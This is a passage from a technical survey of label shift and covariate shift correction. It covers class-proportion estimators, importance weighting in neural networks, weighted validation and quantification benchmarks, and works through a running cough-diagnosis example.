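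Counting predicted classes loses more precision relative to maximum likelihood as the shift grows. In one simulation, two classes are equally common in the source, and a single input is normally distributed within each class, with variance 1 and means 2 apart. If the classes are also equally common in the target, counting needs about 18% more target inputs than maximum likelihood for the same precision, even when the classifier's error rates are known. If one class makes up only 1% of the target, counting needs more than four times as many inputs as maximum likelihood. Most inputs assigned to the rare class are then mistakes near the boundary, and counting treats them the same as the few extreme inputs that almost certainly belong to that class. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (2021) likewise suggests that the gap depends on both the true class proportions and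 how informative the inputs are.

Garg and colleagues also split the error in the weights into two parts. In simplified form, their bound is

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ (1/σ) · [A/√m + B · calibration error]

where m is the number of target inputs, A and B are constants, and σ measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its maximum. The sampling part, A/√m, shrinks as unlabelled target inputs accumulate. The calibration part does not. It depends on how well the chosen calibration method can fit the classifier and on how many held-out source examples are available to fit it. A hospital with a million unlabelled X-rays and 200 labelled ones for calibration would therefore gain more from further labels than from further X-rays.

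The same trade-off limits how fine the summary should be. When Garg and colleagues grouped the true posteriors into bins, more bins always reduced the error, but with estimated posteriors, more bins leave fewer examples to calibrate each bin. This favors methods like bias-corrected temperature scaling, which keep the full probabilities and fit only about one parameter per class.

### Extensions and the 2026 challenger

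The two steps assume that every target class occurs in the source. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) extends them to a target that contains one new class. The hidden label of a target input can then be the new class too, and each round fits a weighted logistic regression to describe how inputs differ between classes. The original procedure is convenient mainly because it never refits a model, and the extension loses that advantage.

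Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, proposed a replacement for EM called LEIP. It works through the target inputs once in order of confidence, instead of repeatedly averaging over all of them:

1. Take the inputs with the most confident predictions and count their predicted classes. The share of inputs to take is the classifier's accuracy on its worst class.
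2. Go through the remaining inputs from most to least confident. Adjust each one's posteriors to the current counts, and add its most probable class to the counts.
3. Adjust the posteriors of all inputs to the final counts, and count the most probable classes again.

LEIP uses only the most probable class, so it depends less than EM on the exact probabilities. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 50 random sets of target proportions for each setting. The table shows the mean squared error of the weights, multiplied by 1,000, for very uneven proportions, with 2,500 held-out images from CIFAR-10 and 1,500 from MNIST.

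| Images and calibration | RLLS | Maximum likelihood | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| CIFAR-10, bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| CIFAR-10, vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| MNIST, none | 2.62 | 2.99 | 3.14 |
| MNIST, bias-corrected temperature scaling | 2.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

LEIP came first whenever the calibration included class constants, sometimes only narrowly. The older methods ranked as they did in the 2020 results, with RLLS ahead on uncalibrated outputs and maximum likelihood ahead after bias correction. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 held-out images, however, RLLS and maximum likelihood with bias-corrected temperature scaling were nearly equal, at 2.78 and 2.81.

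Zhang and colleagues also report that counting source proportions from labels worked better than averaging predictions when calibration was weak. For uncalibrated maximum likelihood on MNIST, counting reduced the reported error from 2.99 to 0.28. This seems to contradict the advice of Alexandari and colleagues, but the two groups may have changed different things. Zhang and colleagues describe choosing between the two methods for the final division that turns estimated proportions into weights, while Alexandari and colleagues changed the value used in every round. With bias correction, the choice made little or no difference in most of the new tests too.

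These results are not enough to make LEIP the default, because both image collections are easy to classify and the shifts were designed to satisfy label shift. Zhang and colleagues assume an accurate classifier that is confident about most inputs. Without one, the method can fail even with perfect posteriors and unlimited data. In the cough example, "healthy" is the more probable class for every patient in the source. When one class is very hard to recognise, Zhang and colleagues suggest basing the first step on the average accuracy across classes, which here selects the half of the patients who don't cough. All of them count as healthy, so the estimated share of ill patients is zero, and it stays at zero when the method moves on to the remaining patients. Maximum likelihood finds the correct 50% from the same probabilities.

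For an accurate image classifier, LEIP is worth trying alongside maximum likelihood. When inputs are ambiguous, maximum likelihood with bias-corrected calibration is the safer choice. If there are too few held-out labels to calibrate the classifier, RLLS has performed better.

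## Applying the correction: retraining with weights or adjusting the outputs

Under label shift, a calibrated classifier needs no retraining, because Bayes' rule converts its source posteriors into target posteriors. Under covariate shift, the correct posteriors are the same in both populations, so they need no conversion. Weights can then help only by changing how the model fits the data. The difference matters most for neural networks, because weighted training often has little lasting effect on them.

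### Moving the threshold under label shift

A two-class classifier makes the fewest mistakes when it predicts illness whenever the target odds of illness exceed 1. In the cough example, the class weights are 5 for the ill and 0.56 for the healthy, so the target odds are nine times the source odds. Target odds above 1 therefore correspond to source odds above 1 to 9, which lowers the threshold on the source posterior from 50% to 10%. Patients who cough have a source posterior of 30.8% and now count as ill, while those who don't, at 2.7%, still count as healthy. If label shift holds, the new threshold cuts the target error from 50% to 20%.

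In a neural network, the adjustment adds the logarithm of each class weight to that class's raw score. Here it adds 1.61 to the score for illness and subtracts 0.59 from the score for health. A hospital can repeat this whenever the class proportions change.

Decisions are less sensitive to errors in the estimated proportions than probabilities are. Treating coughing patients as ill and the others as healthy is the best rule for any share of ill patients between 20% and 80%. An estimate of 40% instead of 50% would change every posterior but no decision. The decision threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing an ill patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, anyone with a target posterior above 10% should count as ill, which in this example means everyone.

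Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested output adjustment on 30 medical image tasks. They measured performance on balanced test data, then drew deployment sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. They adjusted each network with bias-corrected temperature scaling, applying class weights to the held-out images. On the two-class tasks, this reduced the expected cost of the decisions by 25% on average compared with no recalibration. Temperature scaling alone was not enough, and thresholds tuned on the original data did not carry over to the new class proportions. Slightly altering the class proportions supplied to the method gave similar results.

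Few researchers make such adjustments. Of 53 studies that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration. They sampled their own deployment sets by class, which guaranteed that the label shift assumption held. They still consider validation on real data from the new site essential.

The alternative to adjusting the outputs is retraining with class weights, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) examined whether the extra effort is justified. *Online Label Shift* (2023) compared the two methods when class proportions change over time. Retraining a network's last layer on weighted held-out data took more computation than adjusting the outputs, but was often worse and at best about as good.

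### No threshold to move under covariate shift

If covariate shift explains the change in the cough example, a coughing patient still has a 30.8% chance of being ill, and calling everyone healthy is still the best rule. The rule's error rises from 10% to 16.7% because more patients cough, and no correction can prevent that. A fall in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a classifier needs correcting.

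*Shift Happens* (2021) points out that a classifier with the wrong posteriors can still do worse than necessary. The usual remedy is to retrain it on weighted data. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this helps. On simulated covariate shift, a flexible classifier reached 88% accuracy without weights, 85% to 89% with weights, depending on the method, and 92% when trained on target labels. Weighting significantly improved a linear classifier. These results fit the theory that weights matter when the model is misspecified.

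On eight real datasets, most weighting methods performed about as well as no weighting. Lalou and colleagues suspect that poor overlap was one reason, since tuning often selected settings that made the weights nearly equal. Estimating the weights by fitting a normal distribution to each population was much riskier, and cut accuracy on a phishing dataset from 91% to 46%.

### How the effect of weights fades during training

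Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They used 17 class weightings, from 1:256 to 256:1, and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the share of test images classified as dogs followed the weights. Later the differences faded, and for most weightings the result was indistinguishable from that of unweighted training. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with the same class weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time.

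These networks can classify every training example correctly. Once they do, there is no trade-off between examples for the importance weights to affect. Further training lowers the loss by making the network more confident, and the examples nearest the boundary soon account for nearly all the remaining loss.

A small example shows what happens to the weights. Place one ill patient at +1 on a line and one healthy patient at −1, and let s measure how steeply the classifier's raw score rises with distance from the boundary. With the usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, each patient's loss is roughly exp(−s × distance) once s is large. If the ill patient has a weight of 256 and the healthy one a weight of 1, the boundary with the lowest weighted loss lies at

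−log(256) / (2s) ≈ −2.8/s

This is −0.28 when s = 10 and −0.03 when s = 100. As training increases s, the boundary moves back to the midpoint, where it would be without weights. The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, the one as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains this another way. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including an example three times, and repeating a point does not change which boundary is farthest from the points.

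Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved this for linear classifiers on separable data. They bound the difference between the learned direction and the maximum-margin direction by a quantity proportional to 1/log(t) after t training steps. The weights affect the size of the bound, but it still shrinks to zero. Progress can be very slow, since halving the bound's value at 1,000 steps takes a million steps. For a class of neural networks, they also proved that the best achievable margin is the same for all bounded positive weights as the penalty on the parameters shrinks to zero. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) adds that if several solutions have the same maximum margin, the weights may still influence which one training reaches.

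The weights may have had little effect because the images left no doubt about their labels: a clear photograph of a cat shows a cat however rare cats become. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the test after flipping 5% of the training labels. An image that looks like a cat then has a 5% chance of being labelled "dog", so weighting dogs more than 19 times as heavily as cats should make the network predict "dog" for every image. However, the network could still memorise the flipped labels, and the weights still had little effect.

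Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the early phase of training with four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network distinguished the common digits from each other by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model of a network, common classes are learned faster than rare ones by a factor equal to the square root of the imbalance, about 3.2 here. Suitable weights make these learning times nearly equal without changing the end result.

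In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights from 1:128 to 128:1. By about epoch 230, all the networks classified half of the test images as dogs. Vo also tried to test covariate shift by training networks to tell animals from vehicles while changing the ratios of cats to dogs and cars to trucks. Every version had a validation accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about input weights.

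### When weights still matter

Anything that stops the network's confidence from growing can preserve the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of it. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and does not limit the size of the parameters, did not. In the two-patient example, a penalty that held s at 10 would keep the boundary at −0.28, and a weaker penalty that held s at 20 would keep the boundary at −0.14. The strength of the correction then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the shift. In Vo's replication, L2 regularisation restored some of the effect on balanced training data, but it did not help weights correct an imbalance between the classes.

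Stopping training early also helps the weights keep their effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under extreme weights. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, when the weights still have a large effect. The experiments that introduced BBSE likewise trained their CIFAR-10 networks for only 10 epochs, whereas Byrd and Lipton found that accuracy could take up to 200 epochs to settle.

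Weights have a lasting effect when the model cannot separate the data. This is often true when developers keep a trained network and refit only its last layer on new examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that the usual weight is then too small. Let π be the share of the rare class, r the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. For normally distributed classes and squared-error loss, the weight on the rare class that gives both classes the same error rate is

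r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the weight that makes the error rates equal is 7, whereas the ratio of the classes is 4. With unlimited data, the ratio of features to examples goes to zero and the weight equals the ratio of the classes. If the ratio of features to examples is at least twice the rare class's share of the data, no finite weight makes the error rates equal. In tests on photographs, smaller samples also required larger weights.

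Wang and colleagues changed the loss function instead. Cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as an example moves away from the boundary, so a moderate increase in confidence cancels even a large weight. If the loss were proportional to 1/distance, the boundary in the two-patient example would stay at −0.88 however large s became. In image experiments, a weighted loss with a slowly shrinking tail was up to 9 percentage points more accurate than weighted cross-entropy. But the best weights were again larger than the usual ones, and in their theory, a class ten times rarer needs a weight of roughly 1,000.

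Discarding training examples has a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from their balanced data, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. They suggest that developers with enough data could discard examples of the common class instead of weighting. But discarding loses data, and in Stromberg and colleagues' model, well-chosen weights gave lower error than discarding, especially when class sizes were very uneven.

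These complications are a good reason to adjust the outputs under label shift, since the adjustment applies exactly the intended weights. Under covariate shift, the fading effect of the weights does no harm if the network has learned the right posteriors. If it has not, the developer has to stop training early, regularise or refit a smaller model, because no output adjustment is available. The developer can check whether the weights changed anything, without needing labels, by comparing the predictions of a weighted and an unweighted network on the target inputs.

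### Checking the result with weighted validation

Developers usually choose between models by their error on held-out source data. Under covariate shift this estimates the wrong quantity. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) cites cases in which accuracy on one distribution was uncorrelated or even negatively correlated with accuracy on another. Importance-weighted validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007, corrects the estimate in the same way as the training loss:

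1. Set aside labelled source examples before training.
2. Estimate their weights.
3. Multiply each candidate model's loss on each example by the example's weight, and average.
4. Choose the model with the lowest average.

Importance-weighted cross-validation holds out each part of the source data in turn. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), the bias of the resulting estimate of target error disappears as the sample grows. The candidate models should include the uncorrected one and can differ in any setting, such as the power λ used to flatten the weights.

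Under label shift, the class-weighted error is the classifier's error rate within each class, multiplied by that class's estimated target proportion and summed over the classes. Godau and colleagues recommend this measure and found it reliable even when the estimated proportions were slightly wrong. For the recalibrated networks, ordinary accuracy on the original test data differed from accuracy after deployment by up to 41 percentage points, because the test data still had the old class proportions.

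Input weights make the estimate of target error less precise, and it can be misleading even when it looks stable. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the target but only 0.1% of the source, so each member has a weight of 100. A validation set of 200 source patients will contain none of them 82% of the time. If the classifier is wrong about half of this group and 5% of everyone else, its true target error is 9.5%, but the estimate will usually be around 4.5%. When the validation set does include members of the group, each one misclassified adds 50 percentage points. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) describes this pattern. The estimator is right on average but usually too optimistic in small samples, because a few very large overestimates balance many underestimates. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*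 (2016) notes that errors in the weights also carry over into the validation score.

Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias*, reduce the variance by using the fact that the true weights average 1. If the weights in a validation set average more than 1, the set contains too many high-weight examples, and the weighted loss is probably too high as well. They therefore subtract

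β · (average weight − 1)

where β is the covariance of the weighted loss with the weight, divided by the variance of the weight. In the cough example, suppose 28% of the held-out source patients cough instead of 26%. Their weights average 1.025, and the estimated error of the rule that calls everyone healthy comes out at about 17.9%. With β = 0.46, the correction takes off 1.1 percentage points and returns the true 16.7%. Real data correct less neatly, because the loss also varies for other reasons.

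Kouw and colleagues tested this on simulated samples of 50 source examples. Across all samples, the correction made almost no difference. In the 10% of samples with the most variable weights, ordinary weighted validation chose much worse settings, but the corrected version did not.

Across their benchmark, Lalou and colleagues found that actual target accuracy had a correlation of 0.56 with importance-weighted validation scores and 0.98 with validation scores that used target labels. A model with a weighted score close to 100% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. Among the scores that don't use target labels, circular validation had the highest correlation, at 0.71. It predicts the target labels, trains a second model on those predictions, and checks how well that model classifies the source data against the true source labels. Some methods, including kernel mean matching,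 lost up to 10% of their accuracy when tuned without target labels.

### Why weighted validation cannot test the assumption

Even a perfectly precise weighted score depends on the assumption behind the weights. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark of models that stand in for engineering simulations, states this dependence openly, deriving its validation scores from the condition that p(y|x) stays the same. In the cough example, the two kinds of weights give opposite verdicts on the same two rules:

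| Rule | Source error | Estimated target error, input weights | Estimated target error, class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone healthy | 10% | 16.7% | 50% |
| Call coughing patients ill | 20% | 36.0% | 20% |

Someone who assumes label shift will adjust the threshold, validate the result with class weights and conclude that the error has dropped from 50% to 20%. If covariate shift has occurred instead, the adjustment has raised the error from 16.7% to 36.0%. Validation makes the wrong correction look right because it uses the same weights as the correction. More source data or more unlabelled target inputs would only make the misleading error estimate more precise.

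Estimating the target error without weights still requires an assumption about the type of shift. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source examples below it equals the classifier's source error. It then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs below the same threshold. On a range of image and text datasets, it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But it gives the same estimate whether covariate shift or label shift produced the target inputs, so if the true errors differ, the estimate must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

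### What target labels add

A random sample of labelled target examples gives an unbiased estimate of the error without any assumption about the shift. With 100 labels and a true error of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and with 400 labels it is 2. Samples of these sizes are large enough to detect a correction that has gone badly wrong, but not to confirm an improvement of one point.

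Choosing between two classifiers can take fewer labels, because only the inputs they disagree on matter. In the cough example, the two rules disagree only about patients who cough, so the doctors can use the earlier test on 20 of those patients to choose between them. The adjusted threshold is better if most of the 20 are ill, and calling everyone healthy is better if most are healthy. In the second case, the doctors don't need to know whether the reason is covariate shift or a common cold.

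A classifier chosen for its low error on a set of labels looks better on those labels than it is. If ten classifiers all have a true error of 20% and make independent mistakes, the one that does best on 100 labels will appear to have an error of about 14%. Classifiers trained on the same data make similar mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but some labels should still be kept back for the final error estimate.

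Overall error can also hide failures on rare classes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many target labels are needed for a classifier that returns a set of possible classes. Suppose there are ten classes, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the set contains the true class at least 90% of the time within every class. The method then needs at least 57 labelled target examples of each class, because with fewer it has to include that class in every set. If a class makes up 1% of the target data, finding 57 examples by random sampling takes about 5,700 labels.

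## What happens when the wrong assumption is used

A correction based on the wrong assumption can leave a classifier worse off than no correction at all. In the cough example, the target error rates calculated earlier are:

| Correction | If label shift is true | If covariate shift is true |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift: call coughing patients ill | 20% | 36.0% |
| Covariate shift: keep calling everyone healthy | 50% | 16.7% |

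The lower figure in each column is the best that any rule based on the cough can achieve. Mistaking label shift for covariate shift adds 30 percentage points to the error, and the opposite mistake adds 19. Correcting for label shift therefore gives the lower expected error if label shift is more than 39% likely to be the true explanation. This calculation leaves out the common cold, which satisfies neither assumption. If colds explain the extra coughing, the classifier misclassifies about 44% of patients with the label shift correction and about 10% with no correction.

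### Damped and amplified estimates

Each method converges to the target population that its assumption describes. Under label shift, weighting by inputs matches the target's input distribution but keeps the source's class probabilities for each input. Under covariate shift, maximum likelihood finds the mixture of the source's class distributions that is closest to the target's input distribution. The class proportions in that mixture can be wrong even if it fits perfectly.

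With two classes, the error in the estimated proportions follows a simple pattern. Let π₀ be the share of ill patients in the source and π their share in the target. Let d be the average source posterior for illness among ill source patients, minus the average among healthy ones. If label shift is true, averaging the source posteriors over the target gives

π₀ + d · (π − π₀)

If covariate shift is true, that average is correct. The confusion-matrix formula, applied to predicted probabilities, then gives

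π₀ + (π − π₀) / d

unless the result lies outside the range from 0% to 100%. So the wrong method either shrinks the change by a factor of d or inflates it by the same factor. In the cough example, d is 0.168. A true rise from 10% to 50% looks like a rise to 16.7%, and a true rise to 16.7% looks like a rise to 50%.

When the classifier is perfect, d = 1 and the two methods agree. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) simulated 20,000 source and 20,000 target items to show how much classifier quality matters. They compared averaging calibrated posteriors with fitting a mixture of the two classes' score distributions, which assumes label shift.

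| Simulated shift and classifier | True share in source | True share in target | Averaging posteriors | Fitting a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift, strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Label shift, weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Covariate shift, strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Covariate shift, weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

With the strong classifier, the wrong method missed by 3 to 7 points. With the weak one, it missed most of a 40-point rise in one case and turned a 2-point rise into a 67-point rise in the other. (The published settings for the weak classifier imply about 33% in the second row instead of 23.9%, so that figure may be too low, but the estimate would still be far from 60%.)

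Wu and Resnick also point out that averaging posteriors always gives a share within the range of those posteriors. In the cough example, the estimate always lies between 2.7% and 30.8%, even if every target patient is ill. Methods that assume label shift have the opposite weakness and can give estimates of 0% or 100%.

### When averaging posteriors is consistent

After studying the Fisher consistency of estimators under label shift, Tasche examined covariate shift in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*. If covariate shift and overlap hold, the average of the correct posterior class probabilities over the target inputs converges to the true class proportions. Counting predicted classes generally does not give the true proportions unless the classifier makes no errors on the target data.

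Tasche offers a second consistent estimator as a cross-check. It adds up the input weights of all source examples in a class and divides by the total number of source examples. Among 1,000 source patients in the cough example, 80 ill patients who cough have a weight of 1.92 and 20 ill patients who don't have a weight of 0.68, which again gives 16.7%. A disagreement between the two estimators would reveal badly estimated weights or posteriors, but agreement would not be evidence that covariate shift holds, because both estimators assume it.

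Calibration alone does not make the average correct. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 30% to two equally common groups of source patients, whose true risks are 10% and 50%. The score is calibrated, because 30% of these patients are ill. If 90% of the target patients with this score belong to the high-risk group, 46% of the target patients with this score are ill, although the risk in each group is unchanged. Tasche shows that a score gives the correct average for every possible target only if it keeps all the information that x contains about the class. This requirement is stricter than the one for maximum likelihood under label shift, where a calibrated classifier is enough if the class proportions are identifiable.

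### Six estimators on Amazon reviews

González and colleagues tested the effects of these errors on real text with simulated shifts. The task was to estimate the share of Amazon book and electronics reviews that were positive. Reviews with four or five stars counted as positive and those with one or two as negative. Each source set contained 5,000 reviews and each target sample 500. The researchers drew 50 target samples per setting and repeated every experiment 10 times.

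All six estimators used logistic regression on word frequencies:

- Counting the predicted classes.
- The same count, adjusted with the confusion matrix.
- Averaging the posteriors.
- The same average, adjusted with average predicted probabilities for each class.
- DyS, which looks for the mixture of the two classes' score histograms that best matches the target's histogram.
- The EM procedure of Saerens and colleagues.

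For label shift, they drew reviews at random within each class, varying the share of positive reviews from 2% to 98% in the source and from 0% to 100% in the target. This produced 60,500 target samples for each estimator. The table shows the average absolute error in percentage points for shifts in one direction.

| Change in the share of positives | Count | Adjusted count | Average posterior | Adjusted average | DyS | EM |
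|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2.6 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 30 points | 9.2 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 60 points | 21.3 | 9.6 | 21.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 90 points | 47.8 | 5.2 | 44.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 2.9 |

EM was best in all four rows. In the other direction, DyS was slightly ahead at some large shifts, for example 4.5 against 4.9 at 80 points. The adjusted count sometimes failed badly when 98% of the source reviews belonged to one class. Of its 100 worst estimates, 46 came from dividing by a difference of less than 5 percentage points between the true and false positive rates.

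Averaging posteriors gave an error of 11.1 points even when nothing had changed, which is surprising because a calibrated classifier should do well there. The cause is probably tuning. Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, in *An Overview of LeQua 2024*, describe the same effect in a competition on estimating class proportions. They tuned the classifiers on samples with widely varying class proportions, which favoured settings that pulled the unadjusted estimates towards 50%. As a result, these estimates were most accurate when the target's share of positives was about 25 points below the source's. González and colleagues also tuned each classifier on artificially generated samples.

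### The ranking reverses under covariate shift

To simulate covariate shift, González and colleagues changed the mix of books and electronics, at the extreme from all of one to all of the other. They set the share of positive reviews to 25%, 50% or 75% in the source and, separately, in the target. They call the shift "pure" when the two shares are equal and "mixed" when they differ. They tested each estimator on 544,500 target samples. The errors are again in percentage points.

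| Source and target reviews | Share of positives | Count | Adjusted count | Average posterior | Adjusted average | DyS | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix | 50% in both | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Electronics, then books | 50% in both | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Books, then electronics | 50% in both | 7.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| Same mix | 25%, then 75% | 13.8 | 3.0 | 19.3 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
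| Electronics, then books | 25%, then 75% | 34.0 | 26.7 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 29.0 | 20.7 |
| Electronics, then books | 50%, then 25% | 2.9 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 13.3 |

Averaging posteriors had the lowest error in every pure setting, including those with 25% or 75% positive reviews. When a classifier trained on electronics moved to books, EM's error was three times as large. The classifier's scores changed because people write about books differently, and EM treated the change as evidence of a different share of positive reviews.

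This does not prove that averaging handles covariate shift well, because the correct answer in the pure settings was always the source's class share. Averaging has an advantage here simply because its estimates stay close to that share. A method that ignored the target and returned the source's share would have had no error. González and colleagues describe this method as a trivial baseline but did not include it in the experiments.

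Real covariate shift usually changes the class proportions too. Without the three-star reviews, about 70% of the electronics reviews and 82% of the book reviews are positive. Moving from electronics to books would normally raise the positive share by 12 points, which a good estimator should detect. The experiment removed this difference by giving both categories the same positive share. The extreme settings also violate overlap, since a source with only electronics reviews has no examples of how people write about books.

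### Why the mixed setting is not covariate shift

In the mixed settings, EM usually did best, and González and colleagues conclude that EM and the adjusted average are preferable when covariate shift comes with a change in class proportions. They list p(y|x) as unchanged, but they changed the proportions by drawing more reviews from one class and fewer from the other, which also changes p(y|x). Going from 25% to 75% positive multiplies the odds that a given review is positive by nine, so a review with a 50% chance of being positive in the source has a 90% chance in the target.

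When the mix of books and electronics stays the same, as in the fourth row of the table, the "mixed" setting is label shift, and theory predicts EM's success. When the mix changes, the setting combines label shift with a change in the inputs, which is a factorizable joint shift if the category can be determined from a review's text. The results therefore show that EM can work with some change in the inputs on top of label shift, but they are not evidence that it works under covariate shift.

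That tolerance has limits. In the last row of the table, EM had the largest error and plain counting the smallest. Counting probably did well by accident, because two errors partly cancelled. The classifier trained on electronics seems to have underestimated the share of positive book reviews, while counting tends to overestimate a share that has fallen since training.

### When only one subgroup grows

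In another experiment, half of the source reviews were positive. Book reviews made up two thirds of the positive reviews and one third of the negative ones. González and colleagues added or removed positive book reviews to vary the target's share of positives from 25% to 75%, keeping the proportions among all other reviews the same.

They call this local covariate shift, but it satisfies neither assumption. In the source, a book review was twice as likely to be positive as negative. At the 75% end, it was eight times as likely, so p(y|x) had changed. Books also made up a larger share of the positive reviews, so p(x|y) had changed too, as in the earlier example of viral pneumonia.

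The methods that adjust for label shift became less accurate than under true label shift, while counting and averaging became more accurate. Invented error rates can show why. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of positive book reviews and 70% of positive electronics reviews, and wrongly flags 15% of negative reviews as positive. If two thirds of the positive reviews in the source are of books, its true positive rate there is 83.3%. Now suppose 25% of the target's reviews are positive and none of those are of books. The classifier flags 28.75% of all target reviews as positive, which is closer to the true 25% than the 32.1% it would have flagged under true label shift. The adjusted count would have been exactly right under label shift, but here it gives 20.1%.

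A final experiment created a conditional shift by changing the star rating at which a review counts as positive. Every estimator became less accurate as the source and target definitions of "positive" grew further apart. Here too, errors could cancel. When the share of positives rose from 50% to 75% with no change in definition, averaging underestimated the new share by about 15 points. If three-star reviews were positive in the source but negative in the target, the classifier flagged too many reviews as positive, which offset the underestimate and made averaging seem more accurate than it was.

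### Later comparisons

Moreo (2025) repeated the comparison with other data and classifiers in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*. For covariate shift, he fine-tuned three language models on reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes or Yelp, then replaced a growing share of the test reviews with reviews from another of these sites. For label shift, he used ten tables of numerical data and four kinds of classifier, and drew the class proportions at random. Each test sample contained 250 examples.

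The ranking of methods again reversed between the two types of shift. Under covariate shift, averaging posteriors beat the adjusted average, EM and KDEy (which fits a mixture to smoothed score distributions), and those three often did worse than plain counting. Averaging posteriors recalibrated with TransCal, which uses input weights, did best. Under label shift, that method had the worst average rank of the 13 methods, and KDEy had the best.

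The covariate shift half of this study has the same weakness as the Amazon experiment. All three review collections contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the true share of positive reviews was always close to 50%. Always guessing 50% would have been wrong by only about 2.5 points on average, because of random variation in samples of 250. The design also doesn't guarantee that p(y|x) is the same for film reviews and reviews of local businesses.

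Moreo's results also show that correcting for label shift twice can increase error. LasCal, a calibration method, adjusts a classifier's probabilities to the target under label shift. Running EM on LasCal's output adjusts them again, although EM needs probabilities calibrated on the source. For logistic regression on one dataset with few positive examples, the error was 4.5 points with EM alone and 41.2 points with EM after LasCal.

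The LeQua 2024 competition provides a larger test of label shift, with 5,000 training reviews and 5,000 target samples of 250 reviews each. The average error was 2.0 points for KDEy, 2.1 for EM, 2.4 for the adjusted average and 2.6 for the adjusted count, compared with 8.0 for plain counting and 10.2 for averaging posteriors. The organisers also offered a task they called covariate shift, in which they varied the mix of books and electronics. However, they also drew the shares of positive and negative reviews at random, as Esuli and colleagues explain. The task therefore has the same flaw as the mixed setting, and a high score in it is not evidence that a method can handle covariate shift.

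Input weights can correct the adjusted count and mixture methods if covariate shift is known to hold. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) extends importance sampling to mixture methods for data on networks. In the cough example, 91.9% of ill patients and 41.6% of healthy ones in the input-weighted source cough. Putting these rates into the confusion-matrix formula for the adjusted count gives (50 − 41.6) / (91.9 − 41.6) = 16.7%, the correct share under covariate shift.

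### What simulated shifts can show

Simulations work well for measuring how much error a wrong assumption causes, because the experimenter knows the true labels and controls what changes. They cannot show how often each kind of shift occurs in real data. Wu and Resnick point out that sampling by class, which guarantees label shift, is unrealistic for social media research, where nobody knows the label of every post in advance.

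How the methods rank also depends on the size of the simulated shifts. Under label shift, averaging posteriors has an error of (1 − d) times the change in the class share, so its average error depends largely on how many large changes the experiment includes. LeQua 2024 drew the share of positives uniformly between 0% and 100%, so changes of 30 points or more were common. A hospital whose disease rate moves by one or two points a year would see a much smaller difference between the methods, and the extra sampling error of an adjusted estimate could outweigh the benefit of adjusting.

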